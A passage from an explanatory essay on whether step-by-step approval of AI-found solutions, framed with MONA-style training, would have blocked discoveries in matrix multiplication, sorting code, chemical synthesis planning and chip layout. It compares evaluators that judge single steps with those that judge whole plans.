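DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022), a relative of AlphaZero, chose products one at a time by playing a game. The board is a three-dimensional table with one cell for every combination of an entry of $A$, an entry of $B$ and an entry of $C$. A cell holds 1 if the product of its $A$ and $B$ entries is a term in its entry of the answer, $C$, and 0 otherwise. For 2-by-2 matrices there are 64 cells, and eight of them start at 1. In each move the player picks a product and decides which entries of $C$ to add it to or subtract it from, and the program subtracts that contribution from the table. Once every cell is 0, the moves form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move. The player loses a point for each move, so the shortest game scores best.

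Counting the cells that are not yet 0 is a natural way to judge progress. On that count, Strassen's products do badly for most of the game:

| Moves made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's products, in order | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | |
| Schoolbook products | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

$M_1$ sets two cells to zero but makes six others nonzero, raising the count of nonzero cells from 8 to 12. After five moves, Strassen's algorithm is back to 8, while the schoolbook method has 3 left. Strassen's count falls below the schoolbook count only on the seventh and last move. Starting with any of the other six products also raises the count, from 8 to 10, so an evaluator who vetoed every increase would reject any first move in Strassen's algorithm.

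The problem is the score, and a better one is the smallest number of moves still needed to finish. Playing $M_1$ lowers this number from 7 to 6. An evaluator who could forecast it would approve all of Strassen's moves, as MONA's first theorem implies. But for larger matrices, researchers are still trying to find this number. AlphaTensor trained a network to estimate the number from games it had played, which is outcome-based training.

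AlphaTensor's best-known results hold in arithmetic modulo 2, where $1+1=0$. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) credits it with multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice, and with reducing the record for 5-by-5 matrices from 98 to 96.

### Flip graphs and plus transitions

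Later researchers reached many of the same counts without a neural network. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, start from a complete, correct algorithm and change it a little at a time, so that it stays correct throughout. Write $a\otimes b\otimes c$ for the instruction "multiply the combination $a$ of entries of $A$ by the combination $b$ of entries of $B$, and add the result to the entries $c$ of the answer". When two instructions share a factor, a flip rewrites them:

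$$a\otimes b\otimes c \;+\; a\otimes b'\otimes c' \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; a\otimes (b+b')\otimes c \;+\; a\otimes b'\otimes (c'-c)$$

Both sides expand to the same total, and each uses two multiplications. If $c'$ equals $c$, the last instruction adds nothing and the search can delete it, which is the simplest case of a reduction. The search makes random flips and applies a reduction when it finds one.

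Flips and reductions alone can turn the schoolbook algorithm for 2-by-2 matrices, which uses eight multiplications, into one that uses seven. Every intermediate algorithm is correct and uses at most eight. An evaluator who checks whole algorithms, and requires only that each be correct and use no more multiplications than the last, would approve every step. The same evaluator would have rejected $M_1$ if asked to judge single products. Whether Strassen's discovery needed a step that an evaluator would reject therefore depends on whether the evaluator judges products or complete algorithms, and complete algorithms are the better unit here.

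Even with this unit a search can get stuck. Kauers and Moosbauer found an eight-multiplication algorithm for 2-by-2 matrices that no sequence of flips connects to the schoolbook one unless the count changes on the way. With 4-by-4 matrices, Arai and colleagues saw searches stop improving however long they ran, apparently because no reduction was within reach by flips. Their remedy was the plus transition, which makes the algorithm one multiplication longer. It takes two instructions with no factor in common and splits the second:

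$$a'\otimes b'\otimes c' \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; a\otimes b'\otimes c' \;+\; (a'-a)\otimes b'\otimes c'$$

One of the new pieces shares the factor $a$ with the first instruction, which makes a previously impossible flip possible. Arai and colleagues perform that flip immediately. They make a plus transition, which is a temporary setback, whenever the search has gone a set number of moves without a reduction.

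To find out what the setbacks were worth, they ran the search on 4-by-4 matrices with and without them, ten times each, for 100 million moves. Up to about a million moves the two versions did about equally well. After that the search without plus transitions slowed down, while the other kept improving steadily. They plot this gap without giving a figure for it. The final counts for larger searches allow a rougher comparison, again modulo 2:

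| Matrices | AlphaTensor | Flips and reductions, from the schoolbook algorithm | Plus transitions and edge constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 63 | 60 | 60 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 76 | 76 | 73 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 96 | 97 | 94 |

In the 16 smaller formats that Arai and colleagues tested, all three methods tie. Forbidding longer algorithms therefore did not raise the final count in most formats, including the 4-by-4 case, where the original search reached 47 multiplications without any plus transitions. In the two largest formats, the difference is three multiplications, or 3 to 4%. Some of that difference comes from the edge constraints, which make the search solve a small corner of the problem before the rest. Without them, 100 million moves of plain flipping did not improve on the schoolbook count of 125 for 5-by-5 matrices; with them, the count began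 to fall after about a hundred moves. However, Arai and colleagues used a single processor thread, whereas the original search needed massive parallel computing, so the final counts may understate what the two changes achieved together.

An evaluator also has a good reason to allow the setbacks. Arai and colleagues prove that, modulo 2, flips, reductions and plus transitions connect every algorithm for a given format to every other, including the shortest. Someone who had read the proof could adopt a policy of approving the occasional longer algorithm, without knowing which one would lead to a shorter one.

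Later searches adopted the idea. *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025) adapts flips and plus transitions to algorithms with a chosen symmetry, a restriction that leaves far fewer algorithms to explore. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, 2025) improved the bounds for about thirty formats. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (September 2026) treats the plus transition as one of the two ordinary moves.

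### AlphaEvolve and the exponent

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to code, an automatic checker tests the results, and the system builds on the ones that do well. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method uses. *Strassen, minus one*, an anonymous web article, points out that DeepMind's announcement claimed only an improvement on the best known result in this setting, and that others added the stronger claim about a record unbeaten since 1969. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46, but it works only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The order does matter for blocks of a larger matrix, so his method can't be applied recursively as Strassen's can. AlphaEvolve's checker tests finished schemes, so a strange-looking product within a scheme doesn't affect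 its evaluation.

These records concern matrices of a fixed small size, but the larger question is how the work grows with $n$. The exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$, is the smallest power of $n$ that any method can achieve, up to arbitrarily small margins. It is at least 2 because the answer has $n^2$ entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how decades of work brought the upper bound down to about 2.371 by 2024, while many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's models then lowered the bound to 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the computer-checked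 proof, which passed two separate checkers.

A good candidate for a step that might have looked wrong on this path comes from the upper bound. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, rebuilt that half of the result as an explicit algorithm, using a trick for multiplying many polynomials $P_1,\dots,P_{c+1}$ by the same polynomial $A$. Instead of multiplying each one separately, the algorithm forms the $c$ differences $E_j=P_j-zP_{j+1}$, multiplies those by $A$, and adds the results with suitable shifts. Nearly everything cancels. With three differences, for example, the sum is

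$$A(P_1-zP_2)+zA(P_2-zP_3)+z^2A(P_3-zP_4)=AP_1-z^3AP_4$$

In general only $AP_1$ and $z^cAP_{c+1}$ are left, and if $c$ is large enough they don't overlap. The algorithm reads off $AP_1$ and recovers the others one after another from the differences.

This gives $c+1$ products for $c$ multiplications, but it isn't yet a saving. If every polynomial has three coefficients and $c=9$, each difference has four coefficients, so the algorithm takes 36 input numbers, compared with 30 in the ten original polynomials. The gain comes from fitting the middle part of one more product into the stretch of zeros between $AP_1$ and $z^cAP_{c+1}$. Pass does this without lengthening the differences, which gives eleven outputs for nine multiplications. Repeating this in many variables multiplies the gain. By Pass's formula, $c=9$ allows exponents down to about 2.38 and $c=100$ down to about 2.26, and the limit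 approaches 9/4 as $c$ grows.

An evaluator who ranked steps by their immediate savings would not have chosen the first half of this trick. An evaluator with a veto would probably have allowed it, since the algebra is correct and harmless. The step could be approved in either case, because one paragraph about the gap explains its purpose. Pass also wrote his account after OpenAI's proof, which obtains three products at once in the corresponding step. Splitting that step into a useless half and a useful half helps explain the idea, but may have played no part in how the model found it.

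The method also looks weak when first tried on a small case. In Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, a worked example with polynomials of two coefficients gives a bound of 2.74, and a better starting point gives 2.695. Both beat Strassen's 2.81 but are far behind the 2.371 already known. Someone who compared methods by their first numerical result might have dropped this one, although a specialist would know to ask what happens as the polynomials grow. Amanov and colleagues also prove that these ingredients can't give a bound below 9/4 in any combination. In October, a researcher who believed that $\omega$ was 2 could reasonably have read this as a reason to look for other ingredients. A month later it turned out that the method had reached the true value.

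The proof of the lower bound is stranger. It starts from the assumption that some algorithm beats 9/4, and uses that algorithm to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The compression would eventually make the network smaller than a separate argument allows. Relaying a New Scientist report, Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that this separate argument settled a question open since the 1970s. It gave the first bound of its kind that grows faster than the length of the list. OpenAI's paper did not highlight this result, and the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it after publication. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" but was confident that the bound was correct.

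None of these accounts describes an expert looking at a step of the proof and thinking it was wrong. A sensible supervisor would probably have suggested something else to a student who proposed to find $\omega$ by first solving another fifty-year-old problem, but that is a guess. The answer surprised people, as did the fact that anyone could prove it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that $\omega$ was 2. He had thought there was no strong argument either way, but he never expected a proof of any bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Those opinions might have stopped a project from starting, but they are not evidence about its individual steps.

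### AlphaDev's missing instruction

AlphaDev (2023) found a sorting shortcut that leaves out one instruction. DeepMind's announcement said the shortcut looked like a mistake and compared it with move 37. DeepMind trained the system to write short sorting programs in assembly language, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out, by adding one instruction at a time. Its reward depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how fast it was. Larger sorting routines call such programs very often, so small savings add up.

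The program for three numbers has 17 instructions. Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the numbers, in the order they are stored in memory, and P, Q, R and S are the processor's four working slots. The last column shows what happens when the inputs are 9, 4 and 7.

| | Instruction | Result | With 9, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load $y$ into P | | P = 4 |
| 2 | Load $z$ into Q | | Q = 7 |
| 3 | Compare $z$ with $y$ | | |
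| 4 | Copy P to R | | R = 4 |
| 5 | If $z<y$, copy Q to R | R is the smaller of $y$ and $z$ | R = 4 |
| 6 | Load $x$ into S | | S = 9 |
| 7 | If $z>y$, copy Q to P | P is the larger of $y$ and $z$ | P = 7 |
| 8 | Compare P with S | | |
| 9 | Copy S to Q | | Q = 9 |
| 10 | If P was below S, copy P to Q | Q is the smaller of $x$ and the old P | Q = 7 |
| 11 | If P was not above S, copy S to P | P is the largest of the three | P = 9 |
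| 12 | Store P in third place | | third = 9 |
| 13 | Compare R with Q | | |
| 14 | If R is not above Q, copy R to S | S is the smallest of the three | S = 4 |
| 15 | Store S in first place | | first = 4 |
| 16 | If R was above Q, copy R to Q | Q is the middle number | Q = 7 |
| 17 | Store Q in second place | | second = 7 |

A conventional version has one more instruction, which copies Q to S before instruction 14. By then the program has found the largest number, and the remaining candidates for first place are in R and Q. The obvious next step is to copy one candidate to S and replace it if the other is smaller. AlphaDev's program skips this copy and leaves $x$ in S, so in the example S holds 9, the largest of the three numbers, just before the program uses S to fill first place. A programmer reading line by line would suspect that someone had forgotten the copy.

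The program still works because instructions 1 to 7 ensure that R holds the smaller of $y$ and $z$. If $x$ is the largest number, Q holds the larger of $y$ and $z$, so R can't be greater than Q and instruction 14 always replaces the wrong value in S. Instruction 14 does nothing only when R is greater than Q, which can happen only when $x$ is the smallest number and already belongs in first place. If R could hold the larger of $y$ and $z$, the shortcut would fail. For example, if R held 3, the other value was 1, and $x$ was 2, the program would put 2 in first place instead of 1.

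An evaluator who followed this explanation would approve the deletion, and one who didn't could test the shortened program. The program only compares and copies, so its behaviour depends only on the order of the inputs. Three numbers can come in 13 different orders, counting ties, so a program that handles all 13 sorts any three numbers correctly.

Routine testing can also lead to the same discovery. Starting with the 18-instruction version, one could delete each instruction in turn and run every shortened program on the 13 cases, which takes 234 short runs. The program without the copy passes all 13. Someone could approve a search that tries each deletion and keeps what works without believing in advance that deleting the copy is a good idea, so AlphaDev's three-number sort fails the third part of the test. The computer scientists Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack used a more general version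 of this method in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2025). They systematically enumerated candidate programs without machine learning and found three-number sorts as short as AlphaDev's.

Enumeration quickly gets harder as programs grow, so this doesn't settle the question for AlphaDev's longer sorts, which may also be more useful. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that merge sort, a standard method for long lists, gained most consistently from AlphaDev's routines for six, seven and eight elements. Most of AlphaDev's routines for variable numbers of elements (up to three, four or five) made no significant difference.

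Leaving out the instruction may not even have made sorting three numbers faster. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) compares AlphaDev's program with a straightforward C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. After subtracting the overhead of the test, Neri found that AlphaDev's program took about 6% longer. Neri doesn't claim that the faster version is original, because someone had very likely written it before.

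## Chemical synthesis routes that get more complex before they get simpler

Testing a plan for making a complicated molecule can take a team of chemists months, so they have to decide beforehand which plans are worth trying. Most planning software judges a plan one reaction at a time. In 2020, the developers of one such program reported that this had made it miss good plans, which it found once it could treat some groups of reactions as single steps.

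### Planning backwards from the target

Organic chemists usually plan a synthesis backward from the molecule they want. They ask which reaction could produce it and write down the molecules that reaction would start from. Then they repeat the question for each of those, until they can buy everything that remains. Elias J. Corey turned this into a systematic method, called retrosynthesis, in the 1960s. *The logic of chemical synthesis*, a page on the Nobel Prize website about his work, describes it as breaking the target down into simple building blocks. Chemists call each backward step a disconnection because it usually cuts the molecule at a bond.

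The number of possible synthesis plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. *Computational planning of the synthesis of complex natural products* (Mikulak-Klucznik, Gołębiowska and colleagues, 2020) describes Chematica, a planning program now sold as Synthia, with more than 100,000 reaction rules written by experts. Up to about 100 reactions are available at each molecule, so there are up to about $100^5$, or ten billion, possible five-step plans. Complex natural products (molecules that living things make) often need tens of steps.

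A program can't look at all of these, so it needs a score to choose which molecules to pursue. Chemists want to end up with simple starting materials, so the obvious score rewards a step for how much it simplifies the structure, for example by cutting it into smaller pieces or removing a ring. Strieth-Kalthoff, Szymkuć and colleagues (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Retrosynthetic Planning Needs Both Data and Expert Knowledge* that existing programs apply their score after every disconnection. They think this may be enough for simple targets. For harder ones, experts often accept several steps with little immediate gain because those steps prepare an efficient one.

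### Why Chematica missed routes it could have found

For some natural products, Chematica found no route or only a roundabout one, even when every reaction in a workable synthesis was available to it. Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues examined the failed searches and found that the program was particularly unlikely to follow a series of steps that each simplified the molecule little or not at all but led to an efficient disconnection later. This happened with every scoring function they tried, including ones that favoured disconnections according to Corey's rules.

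A score that accurately predicted the remaining work would have solved the problem, but nobody had one. Training a neural network on published reactions is unlikely to produce one, because reaction databases consist mostly of simple, popular reactions. Full syntheses of natural products make up a very small part of these databases, so the training data contains few examples of an apparently useless step that later proves useful.

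Such steps are common in the routes that experts design. In *Chemistry by Design (CbyD)*, Williams, Tran and colleagues (2026) digitised 3,502 published syntheses with 56,640 reactions and followed several measures of complexity along them. One measure, the SAScore, estimates how hard a molecule is to make. In most routes it changes little over several steps in a row and rises sharply once or twice, often when the chemists build the molecule's core. It can also fall on the way to the target, such as when they remove a protecting group, a temporary attachment that shields a reactive part of the molecule.

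Read backwards from the target molecule, a typical expert route has long stretches with almost no simplification and some steps that make the molecule more complex. This pattern depends partly on how complexity is measured, since the steps that count as important differ between measures. Still, chemists planned, carried out and published all these routes, so human experts evidently do approve such steps, at least when they know what the steps are for.

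### Judging two reactions as one

Chematica improved markedly only after Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues gave it sequences of reactions to use as single units. The type most relevant to stepwise approval is the tactical combination, a pair of reactions in which the first backward step makes the molecule more complex and the second greatly simplifies it. If the first reaction fits the molecule, Chematica applies the second automatically, so the search continues past the unattractive molecule in between.

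One of these combinations produces a phenol, a flat benzene ring with an OH group attached. Suppose the target has ten carbon atoms in two fused rings, one of them a phenol. In the laboratory, a chemist can make the phenol by removing hydrogen from a cyclohexenone, a ring of the same size that isn't flat and has a double-bonded oxygen. The first backward step therefore replaces the phenol with a cyclohexenone. This cuts nothing off the molecule and creates a stereocentre, a carbon atom whose attachments can take two mirror-image arrangements.

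But a reaction called the Robinson annulation makes this kind of cyclohexenone from two pieces. The second backward step undoes that reaction and leaves two compounds that suppliers sell, cyclohexanone (a single ring of six carbons) and methyl vinyl ketone (a chain of four).

| | Carbon atoms in the largest piece | Rings | Stereocentres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, with the phenol | 10 | 2 | 0 |
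| After one backward step | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| After two backward steps | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The first backward step gains nothing by itself and adds a stereocentre, so it is a temporary setback like the drop from 5 to 4 in the earlier toy example. But the two steps together remove a ring and leave no piece with more than six carbons. The stereocentre isn't a real problem because removing the hydrogen turns both mirror-image forms into the same phenol, so a chemist doesn't need to control which one appears.

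Chemists had catalogued only about 500 tactical combinations when Gajewska, Szymkuć and colleagues (2019) searched for more by computer in *Algorithmic Discovery of Tactical Combinations for Advanced Organic Syntheses*. They found over 46,000 combinations of reaction classes, or about 4.85 million counting specific variants, and most had no precedent in the literature. Their examples include a short synthesis of a small natural product, which they carried out in the laboratory. According to Chemistry World's *Program finds 5 million synthetic routes to complex chemicals*, the program's routes may be counterintuitive even to expert chemists. An expert who might object to the first reaction alone can see its purpose when shown the pair, as with Strassen's products.

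Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues built about 100,000 of the most useful combinations into Chematica. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, who include some of the same chemists, credit the improvement to about 1,000 combinations carefully selected by experts. The two teams may have counted different things, such as variants in one case and general types in the other. If 1,000 were enough, an evaluator would need to learn relatively few exceptions to the rule that each step should simplify the molecule.

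Besides tactical combinations, the program received about 100 sequences of two or three reactions that convert one reactive group into another. Each step in these sequences looks unproductive on its own. The program can also now apply several reactions at once where the same conditions would trigger them all. The team added what it calls bypasses as well. When the program correctly rules out a promising reaction because another part of the molecule would interfere, it now looks for a preparatory step that removes the conflict, then tries the reaction again.

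The team ran some searches with and without the multistep sequences. One target was ramelteon, a sleep medication. Without the sequences, the program found only a 13-step route after several hours. With them, it took about ten minutes to find an 8-step route that used the phenol combination. The longer route contained no chemical errors, so the program could still find a way to make ramelteon when judging one step at a time, but the drug would have been more expensive to produce. If every step gave an 80% yield and the steps ran one after another, eight steps would turn about 17% of the starting material into product and thirteen steps about 5.5%.

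The loss was larger for very complex natural products, where searches without the sequences typically ran out of time without finding a route. These comparisons remove all the multistep additions together, so they don't isolate the effect of tactical combinations. The searches also had a fixed computing budget, and much longer ones might have found some of the missing routes.

Chematica also lets users forbid particular reactions, which is close to a veto. Chemists often build six-membered rings with the Diels–Alder reaction, and the program's 14-step route to the natural product mevastatin depended on it. When the team forbade the reaction, the program found a much longer but still plausible route that built the rings differently.

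### What chemists made of the complete routes

The team tested whether experts could tell Chematica's plans from human ones. They collected 40 syntheses, 20 that chemists had published between 1999 and 2019 and 20 that Chematica had planned for targets of similar complexity, and redrew them all in the same format. Eighteen synthesis experts then rated each synthesis from 0 to 10 on how likely it was to be a machine's work and on how elegant it was.

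For the machine's routes, 42% of the votes leaned towards a human designer, 45% leaned towards a machine, and 13% were undecided. Given one route of each kind, the average expert would have picked out the machine's about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Experts with more highly cited work did no better than the rest. The machine's routes scored slightly higher for elegance than the human ones, at 4.75 against 4.55.

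The experts judged whether a person or a machine had designed each route, but nobody asked them whether they would carry it out in a laboratory. Still, a route with a plainly foolish step should have looked like a machine's work. The experts' average scores put 10 of Chematica's 20 routes on the machine side, compared with 8 of the 20 published ones, so Chematica's routes hardly stood out.

The team also carried out three of the program's syntheses. The targets were dauricine, which chemists had previously made only as a mixture of mirror-image forms, and two natural products that nobody had synthesised, tacamonidine and lamellodysidine A. The chemists could adjust conditions such as temperature and solvent but could not change the disconnections. All three syntheses worked, bringing the number of Chematica's routes confirmed in the laboratory to 16. The team does not say how many of the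 16 relied on a step that a one-step score would have rejected.

The experts saw nothing especially odd in complete routes from a program that had struggled to plan such syntheses one step at a time. But they knew far more chemistry than any scoring function captures, so this comparison alone can't show that step size made the difference. The ramelteon searches are better evidence because the program's information about individual reactions stayed the same. It gained only the ability to treat some of them as a unit, and the route became five steps shorter. In this case, most of the lost capability came from judging too little of the plan at once.

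Chemists could not have approved every step of these searches. For a complex target, Chematica explores between 10,000 and 100,000 molecules, each with up to about 100 possible precursors. Early versions had a thumbs-up button for feedback, but Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues report that users disliked it and the developers removed it. In practice, people judge the finished routes and don't have to follow the search, just as nobody has to follow the thinking inside the box in Byrnes's recipe.

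Some one-step rules are worth keeping. Chematica heavily penalises a reaction that could happen at more than one place in the molecule, because it may produce a mixture. In a published synthesis of the cancer drug taxol, human chemists took this risk several times and found reagents and solvents that made the reaction happen in the right place. Users can lower the penalty to allow similar risks, but for simpler molecules this usually leads to problems that nobody can fix. Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues therefore recommend a high penalty for most targets of industrial or medical interest. Chematica found no route to taxol, but they attribute that to the size of the search rather than the penalty.

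### Choosing the strategy first

Tactical combinations fix the problem one pair of reactions at a time. Two planners from 2026 settle the broad strategy first and leave more of the detail until later. In *Higher-Level Strategies for Computer-Aided Retrosynthesis*, Roh, Joung and colleagues (2026) hide the parts of each intermediate molecule that won't appear in the target. In one of their examples, a chemist converts an OH group into a triflate, which is easier to replace, and then replaces the triflate to join two carbon fragments. The higher-level plan marks that position as replaceable and contains only the joining step. Because the search doesn't include the preparatory reaction, it can't reject that reaction for a poor score.

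For narlaprevir, a hepatitis C drug, this planner found its first route after 25 rounds of search, while a conventional version needed 331. It also found routes to two natural products, pinolidoxin and pendolmycin, where the conventional version found none. Its plans are less complete than conventional ones, because a chemist still has to choose the hidden groups and add back the preparatory reactions. The laboratory work won't necessarily involve fewer operations, as Kabeshov, Bergonzini and Engkvist (2026) note in *A Return to the Logic-First Spirit of Corey’s Retrosynthetic Analysis*. The method also wouldn't hide the awkward step in the phenol example, since all the ring's carbon atoms end up in the target.

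*Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents SynthEx, a planner built from large language models. One model proposes several strategies, each centred on a key disconnection. Other models turn each strategy into a full route, look for reactions that wouldn't work, and repair those without changing the strategy. SynthEx thus checks each reaction for feasibility, but the overall strategy determines the reaction's purpose. An evaluator could likewise object to a step because it would fail or be dangerous, but not because it brings no immediate gain.

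In one plan, SynthEx had to close a ring between a nitrogen atom and a nearby carbon to turn chanoclavine into lysergol. The plan first attaches chlorine to the nitrogen. Someone who saw only this reaction might think it blocked the atom needed for the new bond. Light then triggers a reaction that moves the chlorine to the carbon, which can now react with the nitrogen and close the ring. The sequence makes sense on paper, but Armstrong and colleagues know of no reported route between these two molecules, and only expert judgement has been used to check this one so far.

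Another plan, for the natural product melonine, shows how an explanation can overcome a well-founded objection. The chemist Jieping Zhu's group had tried to make melonine with a ring-closing reaction and failed, because two parts of the molecule got in each other's way. SynthEx's plan uses the same kind of reaction as its key step, so an evaluator who knew about the failure would have had good reason to reject it. In SynthEx's version, though, the molecule has a double bond where the failed one had a single bond, which should remove the clash. Zhu considers the new route feasible and worth testing, but he co-wrote the paper, so his verdict is not independent.

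SynthEx found complete routes to purchasable materials for 63.9% of 1,098 natural products. AiZynthFinder, a widely used planner that relies on a fixed library of reactions, did so for 13.8%. Armstrong and colleagues trace AiZynthFinder's failures mainly to reactions missing from its library, so the gap doesn't measure what would be lost by judging one step at a time. They also don't report laboratory tests of SynthEx's routes, and a route that is complete on paper may still fail.

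Ten chemists also rated key steps from SynthEx's routes and from published syntheses without knowing which were which. The two groups scored about the same for feasibility, but the published steps scored slightly higher for strategic value. In a random pair with one step from each group, the published step would be rated higher 14 percentage points more often than it would be rated lower. The comparison covered 47 targets for which SynthEx had chosen a strategy similar to the published one. It left out another 23 for which the strategies differed, where experts might have objected most.

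### Designing new molecules

The problem mostly disappears when an AI system designs a new molecule instead of a route to a known one. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to design rentosertib, a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The molecule blocks a protein called TNIK. Chemists check whether a proposed molecule does this by making it and running an assay, a laboratory test that measures its effect on the protein. The assay tests only the finished molecule, so the result doesn't depend on how many odd-looking drafts the software went through, and nobody has to approve them.

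A chemist can still refuse to make a molecule that looks unstable or toxic. This eliminates one candidate, and the software can propose others. Rejecting the first backward step in the phenol example does more damage because it removes every route that passes through the cyclohexenone.

Establishing that a drug helps patients takes clinical trials, not just an assay. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a 71-patient trial of rentosertib that mainly tested safety. Whoever decides on a larger trial can rely on those results without judging how the software arrived at the molecule.

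## Hardware designs that engineers could not explain

Engineers can simulate a hardware design before building it and measure it afterwards, much as chemists can use an assay to test a molecule that no chemist would have drawn. A strange design may therefore pass even if nobody can explain why it works. It is evidence against step-by-step approval only if an engineer would have rejected one of the steps that led to it.

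### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

Google's AlphaChip decides where the parts of a computer chip should go, a task called floorplanning. Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks and plan each one separately. A block contains up to a few hundred macros, large components such as memories, and millions of tiny logic gates called standard cells. Shorter wires save power and let signals arrive sooner, but components that sit too close together leave no room for the wires between them. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers working by hand drew a layout, waited up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate it, revised it, and repeated this for months.

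AlphaChip's agent places the macros one at a time on a grid, from the largest to the smallest. Another program then adds the standard cells in clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected clusters together. Only after that does the agent receive a reward:

$$R = -W - 0.01\,C - 0.01\,D$$

$W$ is the estimated wire length, $C$ measures how crowded the wires are, and $D$ measures how tightly the components are packed. Every reward before the final one is zero. This is outcome-based training, so the agent is not penalized for putting an early macro in an odd place if the finished layout scores well. If each macro counted as a step under MONA, an evaluator would have to estimate how useful every placement was, because the immediate reward would give the agent no guidance until the last placement.

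In *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie says that human designers tend to line macros up neatly, whereas AlphaChip produced curved and donut-shaped arrangements. Suppose the logic sits at the centre of a square block and wires run only horizontally and vertically. A macro 4 units to the right of the centre and 4 above it needs 8 units of wire. Moving it to 3 units right and 3 above cuts this to 6, but breaks the row and leaves an empty corner. An engineer who saw only this placement, before the rest of the curve existed, could reasonably call it a waste of space.

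The finished layouts were less mysterious than the interview's comparison with AlphaGo's move 37 might suggest. Goldie says the curves make the wires shorter, and thinks human designers found them too complicated or too risky to attempt. The ring shape, with the standard cells in the middle and the macros around them, was not unusual. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) notes that this arrangement agrees with experts' intuitions.

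Goldie describes engineers resisting finished layouts, not single placements. AlphaChip's first users were the engineers of Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Each block belonged to an engineer or a small team, who would take the blame if it failed. They chose a weird-looking layout over their own only if it was better on every measure. The developers showed them new results every week for about two years. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) adds that winning the engineers' trust took a long time even after AlphaChip was ahead on the measurements. The engineers were cautious evaluators approving whole plans, and evidence eventually overcame their objections.

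The individual placements matter less than they seem to, because Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced them to make the design constraints easier to enforce. Their 2021 paper describes floorplanning as a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice (here, the complete layout) and receives its reward at once. An evaluator could therefore treat the whole layout as one step, and the layout's score would be the immediate reward in MONA's formula. The agent could still learn to produce curves without anyone having to approve a partly finished layout.

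Before placing each macro, AlphaChip also vetoes every grid cell where the macro would overlap another or push the density above a fixed limit. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that this leaves fewer possibilities to search and prevents many invalid layouts. A veto on individual steps can help a search when it removes only placements that would make the layout unusable, but a veto on crooked rows would also remove usable layouts.

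### Whether AlphaChip beats the alternatives

The loss from forbidding AlphaChip's layouts depends on how much better they are than other layouts, and experts have disputed this for years. In the 2021 paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with Google's engineers on five TPU blocks. On all five, AlphaChip's slowest signal missed its deadline by 10% to 39% less than the engineers' did. Its wires ranged from 6% shorter to 0.3% longer. However, the total delay across all late signals was worse on three blocks, and power use was slightly higher on two.

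Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test that Google ran in 2020. The engineers responsible for 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. The blinding makes this good evidence about Google's blocks in 2020, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the blocks are proprietary and the software licences prohibit public comparisons.

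Igor Markov, a former University of Michigan academic, argued in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the 2021 paper left out critical steps and most of the data needed to reproduce it. *Nature*, which had published the paper, investigated such concerns and in 2024 issued an addendum instead of a correction. Many participants in the dispute have a stake in it. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a company that applies AI to chip design. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov worked for a firm that sells competing software and had co-written one of the studies he reviewed. Andrew Kahng, a leading critic, helped develop RePlAce, an earlier layout program that Google compared with AlphaChip.

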